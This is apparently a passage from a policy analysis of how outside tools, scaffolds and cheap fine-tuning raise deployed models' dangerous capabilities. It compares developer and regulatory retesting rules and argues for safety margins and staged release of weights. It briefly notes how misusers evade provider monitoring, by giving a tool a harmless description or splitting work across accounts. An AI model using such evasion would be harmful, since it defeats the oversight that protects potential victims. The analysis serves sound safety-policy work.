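| Audit of every new affordance | Audit before launch | No clear trigger, because the developer has made no decision |
| EU code | Full assessment before launch if the change is material | Updated report within a reasonable time, if the company learns of it and it is material |
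| Anthropic's six-month rule (2025) | Assessment within about seven months | Assessment within about seven months |
| Anthropic's risk reports (2026) | Next regular report | Next regular report |
| OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions | New assessment if the old reports no longer apply | Not covered by this rule |
| SB 53's transparency report | Required if the developer counts the change as a substantial modification | Not required |

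A developer could combine the two approaches by running a quick test for every new tool and a thorough one every few months. It should compare each result with the last full assessment, not the previous week's product. Otherwise, six tools that each add 2 points could raise the model's score from 38 to 50 without any single change looking material.

### Tools from outside the company

The EU code comes closest to covering third-party tools, but it depends on the company finding out about them. The post-release monitoring it requires should reveal a popular open-source scaffold, but not one that a criminal group keeps private.

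A provider that monitors its service can also learn about new tools from customer traffic. When a customer connects a tool through the developer interface, the scaffold normally sends the model a description of the tool and, later, its output. The provider could search this traffic for new types of tool and add the important ones to its tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest analysing inputs and outputs in this way, then blocking risky uses or limiting how often a customer can call the model. They think such monitoring might reduce the need for large safety buffers. Its main weakness is that an attacker can give a tool a harmless description or split the work among several accounts.

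The firm that builds a tool often knows more about what the tool can do than the company that trained the model. A maker of laboratory robots, for example, could test its connector with several leading models before selling it. But the European Commission's chapter puts duties only on model providers. Unless the robot maker and the model provider cooperate, the provider may have to buy the robot or build an imitation to test the combination.

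Rules that apply only to very expensive training runs also miss most of these improvements. Davidson and colleagues find that fine-tuning a model for an enhancement typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. These figures exclude the cost of skilled staff, but many people who could never train such a model could still afford many of the enhancements.

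All these rules depend on the developer being able to act when a new test gives a worrying result. Clymer and colleagues accept monitoring progress in scaffolds as an alternative to a large safety margin, but only if the weights are secure, so that the developer can withdraw the model. They also want auditors to revoke a system's certification if new evidence invalidates its safety case. If the model's weights are public, revoking certification might stop law-abiding companies from using it, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it.

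Retesting a model after its weights are published can still warn people who might be attacked and help the developer decide whether to publish the next model's weights, but it can't undo the release. The developer therefore needs a margin large enough for the whole period in which people might use the model, not just the few months until the next test.

That margin could be very large. Suppose better tools add 24 points in the first year after release, and the gain halves every year after that. The total is

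24 + 12 + 6 + … = 48 points

With a threshold of 50, only a model that scores below 2 on the day of release would be safe to publish. The score of 38, which was low enough to justify six months on a monitored service, would be far too high. Nobody knows whether real gains shrink like this, so Davidson and colleagues want research on whether the gains have a ceiling.

The main argument against demanding such a margin is that newer models may make the old one irrelevant. If attackers can get a much better model in 2028, it hardly matters that new tools have made a 2026 model somewhat more dangerous. This argument is often good, but only if the better model is just as easy to misuse. A criminal may prefer an old model on private hardware to a stronger one whose provider monitors every request.

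Developers can reduce the uncertainty by waiting before they publish the weights. The EU code lists this form of staged access as an example of a safeguard. While the model is available only through a monitored service, outsiders build tools for it, and the company can repeat its tests with the best of those tools. In the example, the model that scored 38 would reach the threshold after six months, when the company could still keep the weights private.
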